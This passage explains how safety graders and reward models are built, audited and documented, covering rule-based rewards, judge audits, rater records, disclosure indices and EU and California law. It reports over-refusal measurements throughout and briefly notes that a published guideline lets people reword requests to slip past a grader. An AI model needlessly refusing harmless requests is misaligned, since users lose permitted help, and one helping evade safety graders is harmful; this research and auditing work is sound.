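R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a probability from the grader, either for one proposition or for a class such as "ideal", and each w is the weight on that probability. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of known quality to each prompt. For a dangerous request, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply containing the forbidden content. An algorithm adjusted the weights until better replies outscored worse ones by a margin. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. The only human labels were for 518 replies, which the researchers labelled themselves to check and improve the grader's prompts.

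Mu and colleagues compared the result with a chatbot trained on the corrected human labels and one trained only to be helpful:

| Safety training | Replies without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | F1 | Safe replies to real unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

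Members of the research team judged the replies for the first three columns of figures without knowing which chatbot had written each one. F1 combines the first two columns. The last column covers 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and its verdicts came from the propositions rather than from the team.

The rule-based chatbot has the best F1, but the comparison relies heavily on that measure, which may be misleading. F1 also ranks the chatbot with no safety training above the one trained on human labels, even though the untrained one gave unsafe replies to almost a third of the requests that were actually unsafe. The human evaluation used 353 requests, 283 of them harmless. Compared with human labels, rule-based rewards led to about 10 more unsafe replies and 35 fewer needless refusals. On this mix of requests, that is an improvement only if an unsafe reply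 is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. Harmless requests are presumably much more common in ordinary use, which would favour the rule-based chatbot. A developer might still prefer the chatbot trained on human labels for requests about explosives.

The researchers also tried using the rules only as a filter. They fine-tuned a chatbot on the ideal replies and then trained it with the helpfulness reward alone. This chatbot was moderately safer than the one with no safety training, but less safe than the one whose reward included the rules.

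Rule-based rewards make the written policy much easier to find, since anyone with the propositions and rules can see what the chatbot should do. But the grader is a language model, and it still applies its own policy when it classifies a response as judgmental. Chatbots trained with weaker graders also refused more harmless requests. The largest grader classified 93.6% of propositions correctly on average, and the smallest 43.8%. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* acknowledges that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a model's biases. The company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4.

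### What has followed

Later work has mostly kept OpenAI's approach of having a model supply the reward directly and treating harmful and harmless requests separately. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a safety reward for harmful prompts and a task-completion reward for harmless and ambiguous ones. This gave a better balance between safety and refusals than a single preference score for all prompts. Ambiguous requests are still difficult, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) tries to reduce needless refusals by rewarding a model for exploring harmful lines of reasoning before it gives a safe final answer.

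In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) don't train a reward model but use Jev, a commercial judge that answers a fixed question with a probability. On harmful requests, the reward is 1 minus the probability that the reply is harmful. On other requests, it is 1 minus the probability that the reply is a refusal, so a needless refusal directly lowers the reward. Training with this reward and an added term for helpfulness reduced the success rate of a standard set of attacks on a small Llama model from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

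Jev is too lenient. In tests against human labels, it confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies and never confidently flagged a harmless one. During training, the amount of harm it confidently passed, as measured by Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs. In most of them, though, it fell more slowly than the harm Jev could detect, so Jev missed a growing share of the harm that remained. When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to 1 or 0, the amount of missed harm grew in both runs.

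They recommend repeating the checks whenever the provider changes the judge, since a new version can miss different harmful replies. Rescoring their 4,324 test items with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents. The new version missed 29 of the 267 harmful replies with high confidence, one fewer than before.

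## Testing which policy a finished grader enforces

Developers usually test a finished grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels, as Lee and colleagues did with Jev. They often report the result as a kappa, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of judges that score the accuracy of answers, calculates as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Under the study's criterion, a judge is human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of 0.801, the average between people.

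A high kappa shows that a grader reproduces the test labels, but not which policy those labels follow. Suppose a written policy forbids information on methods of self-harm, but the raters marked every reply on the subject without a helpline number as unsafe. If the developer splits their labels at random into a training set and a test set, both sets contain the same mistake. A grader that learned the mistake perfectly then gets a perfect score, higher than that of a grader that follows the written policy.

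Testing a grader against new raters solves only part of this problem. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) describes splitting a dataset so that no annotator contributes to both the training and the test set. A model that has learned the habits of particular annotators should then do worse on the test set. But if the guideline caused a labeling mistake, new raters who read it will probably repeat the mistake. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) similarly notes that developers train and test Llama Guard and other guard models under one fixed definition of harm, so the scores don't show how the models would perform under another.

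Agreement also depends on how the developer combines the human ratings, as the survey of metrics in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows. A verdict that matches the majority vote can be wrong under a rule that lets one rater's objection decide the label.

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, checked a GPT-4o judge in the usual way, against human raters. Three people relabelled 76 replies that the judge had called unsafe and 76 that it had called safe. On average, they reversed about 11% of the "unsafe" verdicts but less than 2% of the "safe" ones. The researchers conclude that the judge is stricter than human raters. However, all three raters were authors of the paper, and they differed widely, reversing 5, 7 and 15 of the 76 "unsafe" verdicts. The check also doesn't show which rule makes the judge stricter. For example,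 it might label any mention of drugs as unsafe, or ignore warnings that the raters took into account.

### Obtaining the written policy

To find out which policy a grader enforces, an auditor first needs the exact text of the written policy that the raters used. The auditor then lists other policies the grader might be following instead, such as an older version of the guideline, the published categories of another guard model that helped label the data, or a crude shortcut like "flag anything that mentions a weapon". If the developer won't share its policy, the auditor can test the grader against the company's public rules, but a mismatch might only mean that the internal rules differ from the public ones.

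An auditor can do most of the audit just by submitting texts to the grader and reading its verdicts. The results can show what rule the grader follows, but not where the rule came from.

The training labels help locate the source of a rule. If both the labels and the grader penalise missing helpline numbers, the rule probably came from the raters or their guideline. If only the grader does, the base model or the mix of training examples is a likelier source. Labels with rater IDs can also show whether one rater or nearly all of them applied the rule.

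The auditor can test these explanations with the full records, which would include each version of the guideline, every individual vote, the adjudication rule and the training settings. The auditor could combine the votes by a different rule and retrain the grader, or train another base model on the same labels, and see whether the suspicious verdicts change.

### Building cases where the policies disagree

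Most ordinary items are useless for telling policies apart. Almost any policy allows a soup recipe and forbids working instructions for a bomb. The auditor needs cases on which the candidate policies give different verdicts, and can often make them by varying one reply. The self-harm statistics for the student's essay could come in four versions:

| Version of the reply | Policy forbids information on methods | Policy requires a helpline number | Policy forbids any mention of self-harm |
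|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks methods, no helpline | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Ranks methods, has helpline | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| No methods, no helpline | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No methods, has helpline | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

The original reply ranks methods and has no helpline number, so all three policies forbid it, and the grader's verdict on it can't show which policy the grader enforces. A grader that checks for methods and one that checks for helpline numbers would get the same score on a benchmark with only the top and bottom versions.

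An auditor can do this on a larger scale by having people record the facts of each item once and using software to apply every candidate policy to them, as Alloula and colleagues did with topic and severity. *PolicyShiftGuard* uses the same design for images. In its tests, many models did better on nudity and violence than on privacy or regulated goods, where the verdict depends on finer details and exceptions. This suggests that an auditor needs the most cases in the latter categories.

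The factual records need checking, because the people in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments reported more features when they weren't also judging whether a policy was violated. Some policies also use words that no software can apply reliably, such as "glorify". The policy's author should label cases that depend on those words by hand.

### Comparing the verdicts

The auditor now runs the grader on the cases and counts how many of the disputed verdicts each candidate policy predicts. Suppose the written policy and the helpline rule disagree on 100 cases, and the grader's verdict matches the helpline rule on 85 of them. The helpline rule then describes the grader better, although the other 15 cases suggest that the rule is incomplete. If the grader reads its policy from the prompt, the auditor also runs the steerability and rewording tests at this stage.

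Running a second grader with the same prompt can show how much each grader adds to the written policy, but only if both judge the same items. Hashemzadeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus the prompt they had used for GPT-4o. Claude Opus judged about 36% of one chatbot's replies safe, averaged over 19 categories of harm, while GPT-4o judged 17% safe. In another check on the same chatbot, the two graders agreed on 92% of replies, which would be impossible if their rates differed by 19 points on those replies. The samples or the procedures must have differed, so the gap can't be attributed to a difference in policy.

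Results should be reported separately for each rule, because an average can hide a rule that the grader barely enforces. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models on cases built from the written policies of particular organisations and platforms, using paired safe and unsafe examples. On Instagram's rules, the models' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

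Specially built cases can't show how often a wrong policy matters in practice, because the auditor chose them for being contentious. For that, the auditor needs a random sample of real conversations, with labels from someone who knows the written policy well. The number of items required is

n = z² · p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate of disagreement between the grader and the written policy, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of about 10% to within 2 percentage points, the auditor needs 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02², or about 864 items.

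An auditor who wants equally precise estimates for English and Malay replies needs about 864 replies in each language, and ten categories of harm would take 8,640. Even then, the margin on the difference between two groups is about 2.8 points, so rates of 10% and 12% could easily differ by chance. The 11% that Hashemzadeh and colleagues found comes from 76 items, which gives a margin of about 7 points. Having three people label each item doesn't triple the sample size.

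### Inferring the rule from the verdicts

The grader may follow a rule the auditor didn't think to list. Oesterling and colleagues developed Annotator Policy Models to find such rules from labels alone. Each is a simple model that predicts a rater's verdicts from what a text mentions. The method should also work on graders, since the researchers first tested it on five general-purpose language models prompted to judge safety.

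The researchers first had GPT-4o list safety-related words and phrases from the BeaverTails dataset. They removed near-duplicates, grouped similar terms and had GPT-4o name each group, which produced 483 concepts. For example, "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings, then marked the concepts present in each text, about ten on average.

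The concepts record what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful. Every rater's model starts from the same concepts for a given text, so any difference between two models must come from the raters' labels.

Oesterling and colleagues fitted two types of model. One is a logistic regression without negative weights:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃), with every w ≥ 0

Each c is 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 otherwise, and b sets the starting point, normally "safe". The other type is a list of rules, such as "weapon AND instructions" or "drug AND dosage". A text is unsafe if any rule applies.

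To compare two raters, the researchers list the concepts or rules that appear in only one of the raters' models. They tested this method on differences they had planted by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. As expected, the concepts found only in the weapons-are-safe model were about drugs, and those found only in the drugs-are-safe model were about weapons. This was an easy test because each planted difference was large and matched many concepts in the vocabulary. Two raters who disagree about how much detail counts as instructions would be harder to tell apart.

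On BeaverTails replies about drugs and weapons, the models correctly predicted 71 to 91% of labels on texts they hadn't seen. Accuracy was highest for the dataset's own human labels and ranged from 71 to 83% for the five language models. Some large gaps don't show up in the accuracy figures. For example, one rule list was right 73% of the time but caught only 47% of the replies its rater had called unsafe.

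The language models disagreed with each other on 10 to 20% of replies, and the simple models were wrong at least roughly that often, so an auditor shouldn't rely on a simple model to explain a single disputed verdict. A pattern that recurs over hundreds of verdicts is more trustworthy.

A more basic limit is that these models can only learn reasons to call a text unsafe. No concept can lower the score, and the vocabulary leaves out negations such as "no mention of a weapon". The researchers chose this design to avoid absurd rules, such as one that makes a text safe because it discusses food. But it also prevents the model from learning that a helpline number makes a reply acceptable. If the model were applied to the grader in the example, it would probably show that the grader treats self-harm as unsafe, unless the auditor had added a concept such as "reply omits a helpline".

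### Rules found in human ratings

For the human ratings in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues built a separate vocabulary that also covered the chatbot's behaviour, such as asking a follow-up question. They fitted a rule list to each rater's judgments and compared it with one fitted to the experts' gold labels. The comparison pointed to raters who judged the user instead of the reply, and to others who objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question.

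The researchers also fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. The model for Millennials, but not the one for older raters, had a rule for conversations in which someone presented a false claim as true and a kind, empathetic chatbot changed the subject. In one, the user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot talked warmly about nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

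Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. A grader trained on majority labels would not learn these objections. This pattern was weaker for women, White raters, the youngest raters and raters with a degree, who were the largest groups in their categories and so had the most influence on the majority.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the missing rules to the majority's model. Since an added rule can only mark more texts unsafe, this would always make the policy stricter, much like marking a text unsafe whenever any one group objects. They also stress that the findings about groups are descriptive. The models show which conversations a group's majority objected to, but not why, and they can't predict what an individual will think. With only 350 conversations, some of the rules may rest on very few examples.

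### Rules with exceptions

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for inferring rules that record both what led a grader to its verdict and what it overlooked. For each text, a language model suggests reasons for and against the verdict. Another program estimates which words influenced the grader most, and a language model discards any reason that those words don't support. When one grader flagged a cook's question about cutting the heads off fish, the inferred explanation was that it did so because of "cutting off heads" and despite the "culinary context". The method then merges similar explanations into general rules.

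The merged rules reproduced 57% to 98% of the verdicts of two guard models, Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. The highest figures came from collections of harmful requests, such as HarmBench, where a rule that flags everything would do almost as well. On XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the rules reproduced 60% of Llama Guard's verdicts and 74% of Granite Guardian's.

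People found the rules hard to use. Gajcin et al. recruited 18 colleagues, gave half of them the rules and half the output of an older method, and asked them to predict the grader's verdicts on ten prompts. Those with the rules were right 60% of the time and the others 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The study was small, but its test is good for any audit. If the policy's author can't predict the grader's verdicts after reading the inferred rules, the audit hasn't yet explained the grader.

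### Inferring principles from preferences

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between replies, so their auditors need methods that explain why raters chose one reply over another. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the raters' choices:

maximise: agreement(raters' choices, model's choices under c), subject to: |c| ≤ n

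Here c is the list, which the researchers call a constitution, and n is the maximum number of principles. A language model reads each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the data, and the method keeps those that best predict the choices.

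To test the method, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one inferred from 65 pairs. With the original labels, the constitution made little difference because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them. So when a model's judgments are already close to the raters', its agreement with their labels is weak evidence that the constitution lists the right principles.

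The principles may also match the raters' choices by coincidence. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions can explain the same choices equally well, and that none of them shows what the raters were thinking. For instance, they found that picking the "overly lengthy" reply matched about 57% of choices in two datasets, though presumably few raters meant to reward padding.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extract features from the replies instead of asking a language model for principles. Their software breaks the difference between two replies' embeddings into 32 features, about four of which are active in any pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and another checks the description on new pairs. A regression then estimates how each feature affects the chance that raters choose a reply, holding the difference in length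 constant.

Labels on paired replies can show raters' preferences only about features that differ between the replies. If both replies in every pair include a helpline number, the labels can't show what the raters think about leaving it out. An auditor can find this gap before looking at any labels, and then collect pairs in which only one reply includes the number.

Across seven datasets, the features achieved an average of 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. They also showed that two of the datasets reflect opposing safety policies, so a developer who mixes them is training on both. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing the request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points.

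Movva and colleagues then reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which visitors had preferred an unsafe reply to a refusal. A reward model trained on the changed data rose from 8.9% to 46.2% accuracy on a set of safety questions where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities didn't get worse. In their own comparison, the method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the preference against refusals. Inverse Constitutional AI is useful when an auditor has only a few dozen comparisons or wants principles that a language model can apply directly. Neither method proves that a feature caused the raters' choices.

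Raters may have no stable reason for some choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives examples in which raters scored identical exchanges very differently, including one with just "Hello" and a suitable greeting in reply. If raters often do this, any rule inferred from their choices partly describes noise. Showing them some items twice would reveal how much.

### Confirming the rule with edited cases

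An auditor can test an inferred rule by changing a text and checking whether the verdict changes as predicted. Oesterling and colleagues took texts that a rater had called unsafe and used a simple model that predicts that rater's verdicts to find the concepts responsible. GPT-4o then made the smallest edits that should change the model's prediction to "safe", such as replacing a dangerous item with a harmless one. The simple models' predictions matched the raters' new verdicts on a majority of the edited texts. In some cases, GPT-4o only added a disclaimer that the description was fictional. If a verdict changes after such an edit, the grader may be responding only to the disclaimer, so someone should read the edits.

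The auditor in the helpline example could take 100 replies that the grader flagged and add a helpline number to each without changing anything else. As a control, the auditor could add a public library's telephone number to the original versions of the same replies. If the helpline number changes 80 verdicts to "safe" and the library's number changes 5, the inferred rule looks right. If each changes about 80, the grader is responding to telephone numbers in general. The auditor should also remove the helpline number from replies that the grader passed, since a correct rule should work in both directions.

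If the original raters are still available, they can judge the same edited replies. If they also change their labels when the helpline appears, the grader learned the rule from them, and the developer has to correct the guideline and collect new labels. If the raters ignore the helpline, the grader probably picked up an accidental pattern in the training examples. The developer can keep the old labels and add examples that break the pattern, such as harmless replies without a helpline and dangerous ones with it.

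## Documenting the guideline, the raters and the decisions

An auditor who suspects that a grader learned its helpline rule from the raters can check only if the developer has recorded who the raters were and what instructions they had. These records are easy to keep during labelling but much harder to reconstruct two years later, when the vendor has moved its staff to other projects and nobody remembers which draft of the guideline the raters used.

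### Tracing a verdict

Suppose a grader blocks a reply that gives a student statistics on self-harm, and the student's school asks why. An investigator at the company first looks up the grader's version, cutoff and base model. The investigator then finds the training examples most like the blocked reply and checks whether people or a model labelled them. If people did, the investigator also needs each rater's vote and the rule for settling disagreements.

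The investigator also needs the version of the guideline in force on the day of labelling. Raters who worked in March may have followed a clause that its author deleted in April. If the clause caused the verdict, the school will want to know who approved it and whether that person still agrees with it. Even with all these records, the investigator can only narrow down the causes, because a trained grader's verdict depends on its base model and on thousands of examples.

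Such a file can easily omit how the developer treated raters who disagreed. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan et al., 2022) cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work that was rejected or unpaid. It also cites research finding that workers often see the client as better informed, so they try to judge as the client would instead of resolving ambiguities themselves. If raters expect to lose pay for a dissenting vote, their votes partly reflect their guesses about how the developer would judge. A developer should therefore keep the rejection rules, the screening test and any answers that supervisors gave to raters' questions, including those in chat channels, because these answers can change the policy as much as an edit to the guideline.

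### What existing formats cover

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for recording this information. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. A datasheet covers why and how a dataset was made, who collected it, what they were paid and who maintains it. One part covers labelling, but a general description of the procedure is enough to complete it.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements, from the same year, focus on language and people. They include the demographics of the annotators and, unusually, of the people who developed the annotation guideline, but no item covers how to turn conflicting votes into a label.

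CrowdWorkSheets has the most detail on raters. Its 25 questions cover the precise instructions, how the developer chose their wording, which perspectives the developer sought or screened out, pay, channels for feedback, and how individual answers relate to the released labels. Díaz and colleagues fill in part of the form for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity. The imaginary team recruits people who have experienced online harassment. Its members agree on a set of tweets they consider unambiguously toxic, then reject anyone who doesn't label those tweets toxic. This is screening by agreement, with the same risks as in real projects, but a reader of the form can see how raters were screened and object.

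Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe a finished model's intended uses, training and test data, and performance for different groups. A developer can complete one without mentioning the raters. Reward Reports, proposed in 2022 for reinforcement learning systems, record what a system is meant to optimise and how its designers change it over time. They are the best template for a change log, but they weren't designed to record votes.

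Developers of graders would need to combine several of these forms and add the name or role of whoever approved each version of the guideline, along with an account of any labels that came from models. All five formats date from 2022 or earlier, before developers commonly used language models as raters. The Judge Card doesn't cover these additions either, because it describes tests of a finished judge.

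### What developers disclose

The papers on four public graders differ a good deal in how much they disclose about their labels:

| | Llama Guard | Nvidia's Aegis | BeaverTails moderation model | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | In-house red team, size not given | 12 people (first version) | About 70 people, from roughly 200 applicants | Mostly several Qwen models |
| Checks on raters | Not described | Leads rechecked at least 15% of the work (first version) | 90% on an entry test, then 90% agreement on samples from each batch | Small set of human labels as a reference |
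| Labels per item | Not given | At least three (first version) | One, in the version used for training | Several model votes |
| Rule for conflicts | Not given | Missing for the first version; majority vote for the second, with ties left open | None needed for single labels; not given for the larger dataset | Vote among models |

All four publish their harm categories, but none names a person who approved them. A reader could learn what Llama Guard is supposed to forbid, but not how many red-teamers decided that a particular reply was forbidden. The BeaverTails paper gives the most detail about its raters, and it also describes a change of procedure midway through labelling, which most developers would probably leave out.

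Google and Nvidia also reported how other models influenced the training data for ShieldGemma and Aegis2.0, which a reader couldn't have worked out from the harm categories.

Companies disclose less about the data behind their main chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for sufficient disclosure. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its data. One covers the instructions for its main sources of new human-generated data, and another covers the pay, location and legal protections of the workers who produced that data.

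| Company | Data acquisition score |
|---|---|
| IBM | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% |
| Writer | 58% |
| Google, Meta | 33% |
| Anthropic | 25% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 17% |
| OpenAI | 8% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% |

The average was 31%. OpenAI scored 8%, which is one indicator out of twelve, so it can't have received credit for both instructions and labour practices. The three companies that scored zero received credit for neither. Meta earned the point for its instructions in 2024 but lost it in 2025.

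A company can get a perfect score without making the instructions public. Wan and colleagues also give a point when a company says it lacks the information and names the party that holds it, and they generally give one when a contract forbids disclosure. The index assesses each company's flagship model, so a company could fully describe its chatbot's training data and disclose nothing about the graders that filtered that data.

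Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter, so the drop isn't a clean measure of growing secrecy. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell, from 74% to 30%. For the other companies it scored, the team started from public information.

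### What the law requires

The most specific rule on labelling in the European Union's AI Act is Article 10, which covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires companies to have suitable practices for preparing data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". Companies must also address their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For a grader, that should mean stating whether its labels are prescriptive or descriptive.

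Article 10 also requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". That standard is better suited to annotators' misreadings of instructions than to differences in their values.

These rules don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. VdA, a Portuguese law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the original date for stand-alone systems as 2 August 2026.

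A grader that filters a general-purpose chatbot probably falls outside Article 10. If a company used the same grader inside a high-risk system for schools, Article 10 might cover its labels. The company's technical file would then have to cover labelling procedures, according to VDE, a German engineering association. The consultancy Advisori, in *Training data, bias detection and data quality for high-risk AI systems*, adds that market surveillance authorities must be able to inspect the documentation. Advisori doesn't mention a right for the public to read it.

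Separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025, with penalties from 2 August 2026, as Wan and colleagues note. Annex XI of the adopted text (European Union, 2024) requires technical documentation on the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the type, origin and curation of its data. A reward model and the guideline behind it plausibly fall under "what the model is designed to optimise for". But the passage on data gives cleaning and filtering as examples of curation and doesn't mention annotation, so a company could argue that a summary is enough.

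Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI for public use in the state to post a "high-level" summary of their training data. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, notes that the statute doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism or provision protecting trade secrets. For labelled datasets, the summary has to cover the types of labels used. A developer could presumably satisfy that by listing "safe" and "unsafe", without saying who applied them.

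It is also doubtful that the law covers a grader itself. CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems* reports that the law defines generative AI as AI that can produce synthetic content, whereas a guard model produces a verdict. Many graders also run only inside a company, not "for public use". The law more clearly covers a chatbot trained on the grader's scores.

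| Document | Applies from | Who can see it | Is the rater guideline in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU file on a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities | Labelling procedures are; the full text may not be |
| EU technical documentation on a general-purpose model | August 2025 | Regulators | Arguably, as a design choice or curation method |
| EU information for companies building on the model | August 2025 | Those companies | Arguably, in summary |
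| EU public summary of training data | August 2025 | Everyone | Probably not |
| California AB 2013 summary | January 2026 | Everyone | Probably not |

The only rule that mentions annotation therefore doesn't cover most chatbot graders, though other rules do apply to chatbots. None of these rules clearly gives members of the public a right to read the instructions that raters followed.

### Reasons for secrecy

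A published guideline can help people evade the grader. If a clause forbids instructions "specific enough to follow", a burglar can ask for something slightly vaguer. This is a weak reason to withhold the guideline when anyone can download the grader, since an attacker can test as many wordings as they like in private. It is a stronger reason when the grader runs only on the company's servers, where staff can spot and block someone who keeps probing. Even then, it justifies withholding lists of code words and borderline examples, but hardly the adjudication rule or the number of raters.

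Privacy is a better reason for withholding individual votes. Demographic details can identify raters in small groups, as in DICES, and people who label hate speech have good reason to keep their votes private. Díaz and colleagues warn developers to take extra care when publishing demographic information. A developer can publish totals, merge small groups and keep the individual votes under random IDs for auditors.

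Companies most readily cite trade secrecy as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic said that information was proprietary for 27 of the index's 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, including the risk that disclosures about training data would help someone poison it. The concern about trade secrets has some basis, because a good guideline takes months of work that a competitor could copy in an afternoon. IBM nonetheless disclosed enough to satisfy all twelve data acquisition indicators. Its example may not persuade companies that serve mostly consumers, however, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers give a company more reason to be open.

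Legal exposure is the objection to publishing that is hardest to answer. Meta's leaked standards prompted a letter from a senator, and any plaintiff's lawyer would want a document that labels a harmful reply "acceptable". A company's lawyers might then advise it to write less down, which would make verdicts harder to trace than if it kept good records private. So a duty to keep records probably matters more than a duty to publish all of them.

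Staged access would meet most of these objections. The public would get the policy, the size and makeup of the rater pool, the adjudication rule and a list of changes. Business customers would also get the full guideline, and auditors would get the individual votes and old drafts under a confidentiality agreement. The developer could publish a digital fingerprint of each guideline (a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does). An auditor could then confirm years later that the document is the one the developer had when it published the fingerprint.

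Partial disclosure has some precedent. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think this level of detail weakens security little, if at all.

But staged access can become an excuse for telling the public nothing. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, argues that private disclosure alone can't produce the trust that public transparency does. It was writing about the effects of AI models on society, but the objection applies here too, especially if the developer chooses the auditor and can end the arrangement. Researchers also need guidelines to study. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025), in *Better pay, clearer guidance*, say that testing the design of annotation instructions is crucial for developing annotation standards, which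 they consider a prerequisite for scientific review and effective human oversight. A compromise would be to publish everything in each guideline except the dangerous examples once a new version has replaced it.

### A record for an invented grader

Lantern is an imaginary guard model for a homework chatbot. Its developer could publish the following page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and use | Lantern 2.1, released 1 June 2026. Blocks unsafe replies to students aged 14 to 18. Not tested as a reward for training other models. |
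| Written policy | Version 3. The head of safety approved it on 4 March 2026. The consulting psychologist objected to allowing statistics that rank methods of self-harm, and the head of safety overruled the objection. |
| Guideline | 3.0 (4 March) and 3.1 (20 April). Version 3.1 adds that a missing helpline number does not by itself make a reply unsafe. Raters relabelled all 310 self-harm items under it. |
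| Raters | 18 contractors in Ireland and the Philippines, aged 22 to 51, hired through a vendor and paid by the hour. None was a student. |
| Screening | 27 applicants took a test of 40 items whose answers follow from the guideline. The pass mark was 34. No contested items. |
| Human labels | 6,000 replies, three votes each. All 18,000 votes kept under random IDs. |
| Adjudication | 5,100 replies had unanimous votes. Majority vote settled 804. The psychologist decided the 96 split votes on self-harm and went against the majority in 21. |
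| Model labels | A prompted language model labelled 4,000 further replies under guideline 3.1. Staff checked 400 and changed 22. Exact model version and prompt on file. |
| Base model and training | Llama 3.1 8B. 8,000 labels for training, 2,000 for testing. |
| Cutoff | 0.25, because the head of safety judged a missed unsafe reply three times as bad as a needless block. |
| Policy test | On 200 new cases where guideline 3.1 and a "no helpline means unsafe" rule disagree, Lantern followed the guideline in 178. |
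| Known problems | English only. Flags too many replies about wartime atrocities in history lessons. |
| Changes since release | 12 June: cutoff lowered from 0.35 to 0.25 after a complaint from a school. Approved by the head of safety. |
| Access | Public: this page and the policy. Schools: the guideline. Auditors: votes, old drafts and raters' questions, under a confidentiality agreement. |

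## Reusing graders and labels for the next generation of models

Suppose the developer of Lantern starts work on version 3 with 10,000 existing labels and a working grader. The cheapest plan is to keep the old labels, add a few thousand more, and let Lantern 2.1 do much of the new labelling. Both the old labels and those produced by Lantern 2.1 can carry the old safety policy into the new grader. If nobody reviews what carries over, the result is policy lock-in.

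An old policy can persist when a developer keeps old labels in a new training set, has an old grader or another model label the new data, builds the new grader on a base model that an old grader helped to train, or judges the new grader by categories and benchmarks that reflect an older policy. There are public examples of all of these except persistence through the base model, which is only plausible so far.

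### Old labels in new training sets

The reward model ArmoRM learned its safety score from the BeaverTails labels, so it picked up some of the judgments that the Peking University team taught its raters. A company that uses ArmoRM today would have to trace the safety score back to a 2023 dataset to find out whose view it reflects.

Reusing old texts with new labels is less of a problem. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data among the training sources for ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Llama Guard. Meta labeled the texts itself for the original Llama Guard, but it still inherited Anthropic's choice of cases. Crowdworkers in 2022 wrote about the harms they could think of, which probably didn't include an AI agent emptying someone's bank account. *TRACE* lists only the sources, so it doesn't show whether later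 versions of Llama Guard reused the old labels as well as the texts.

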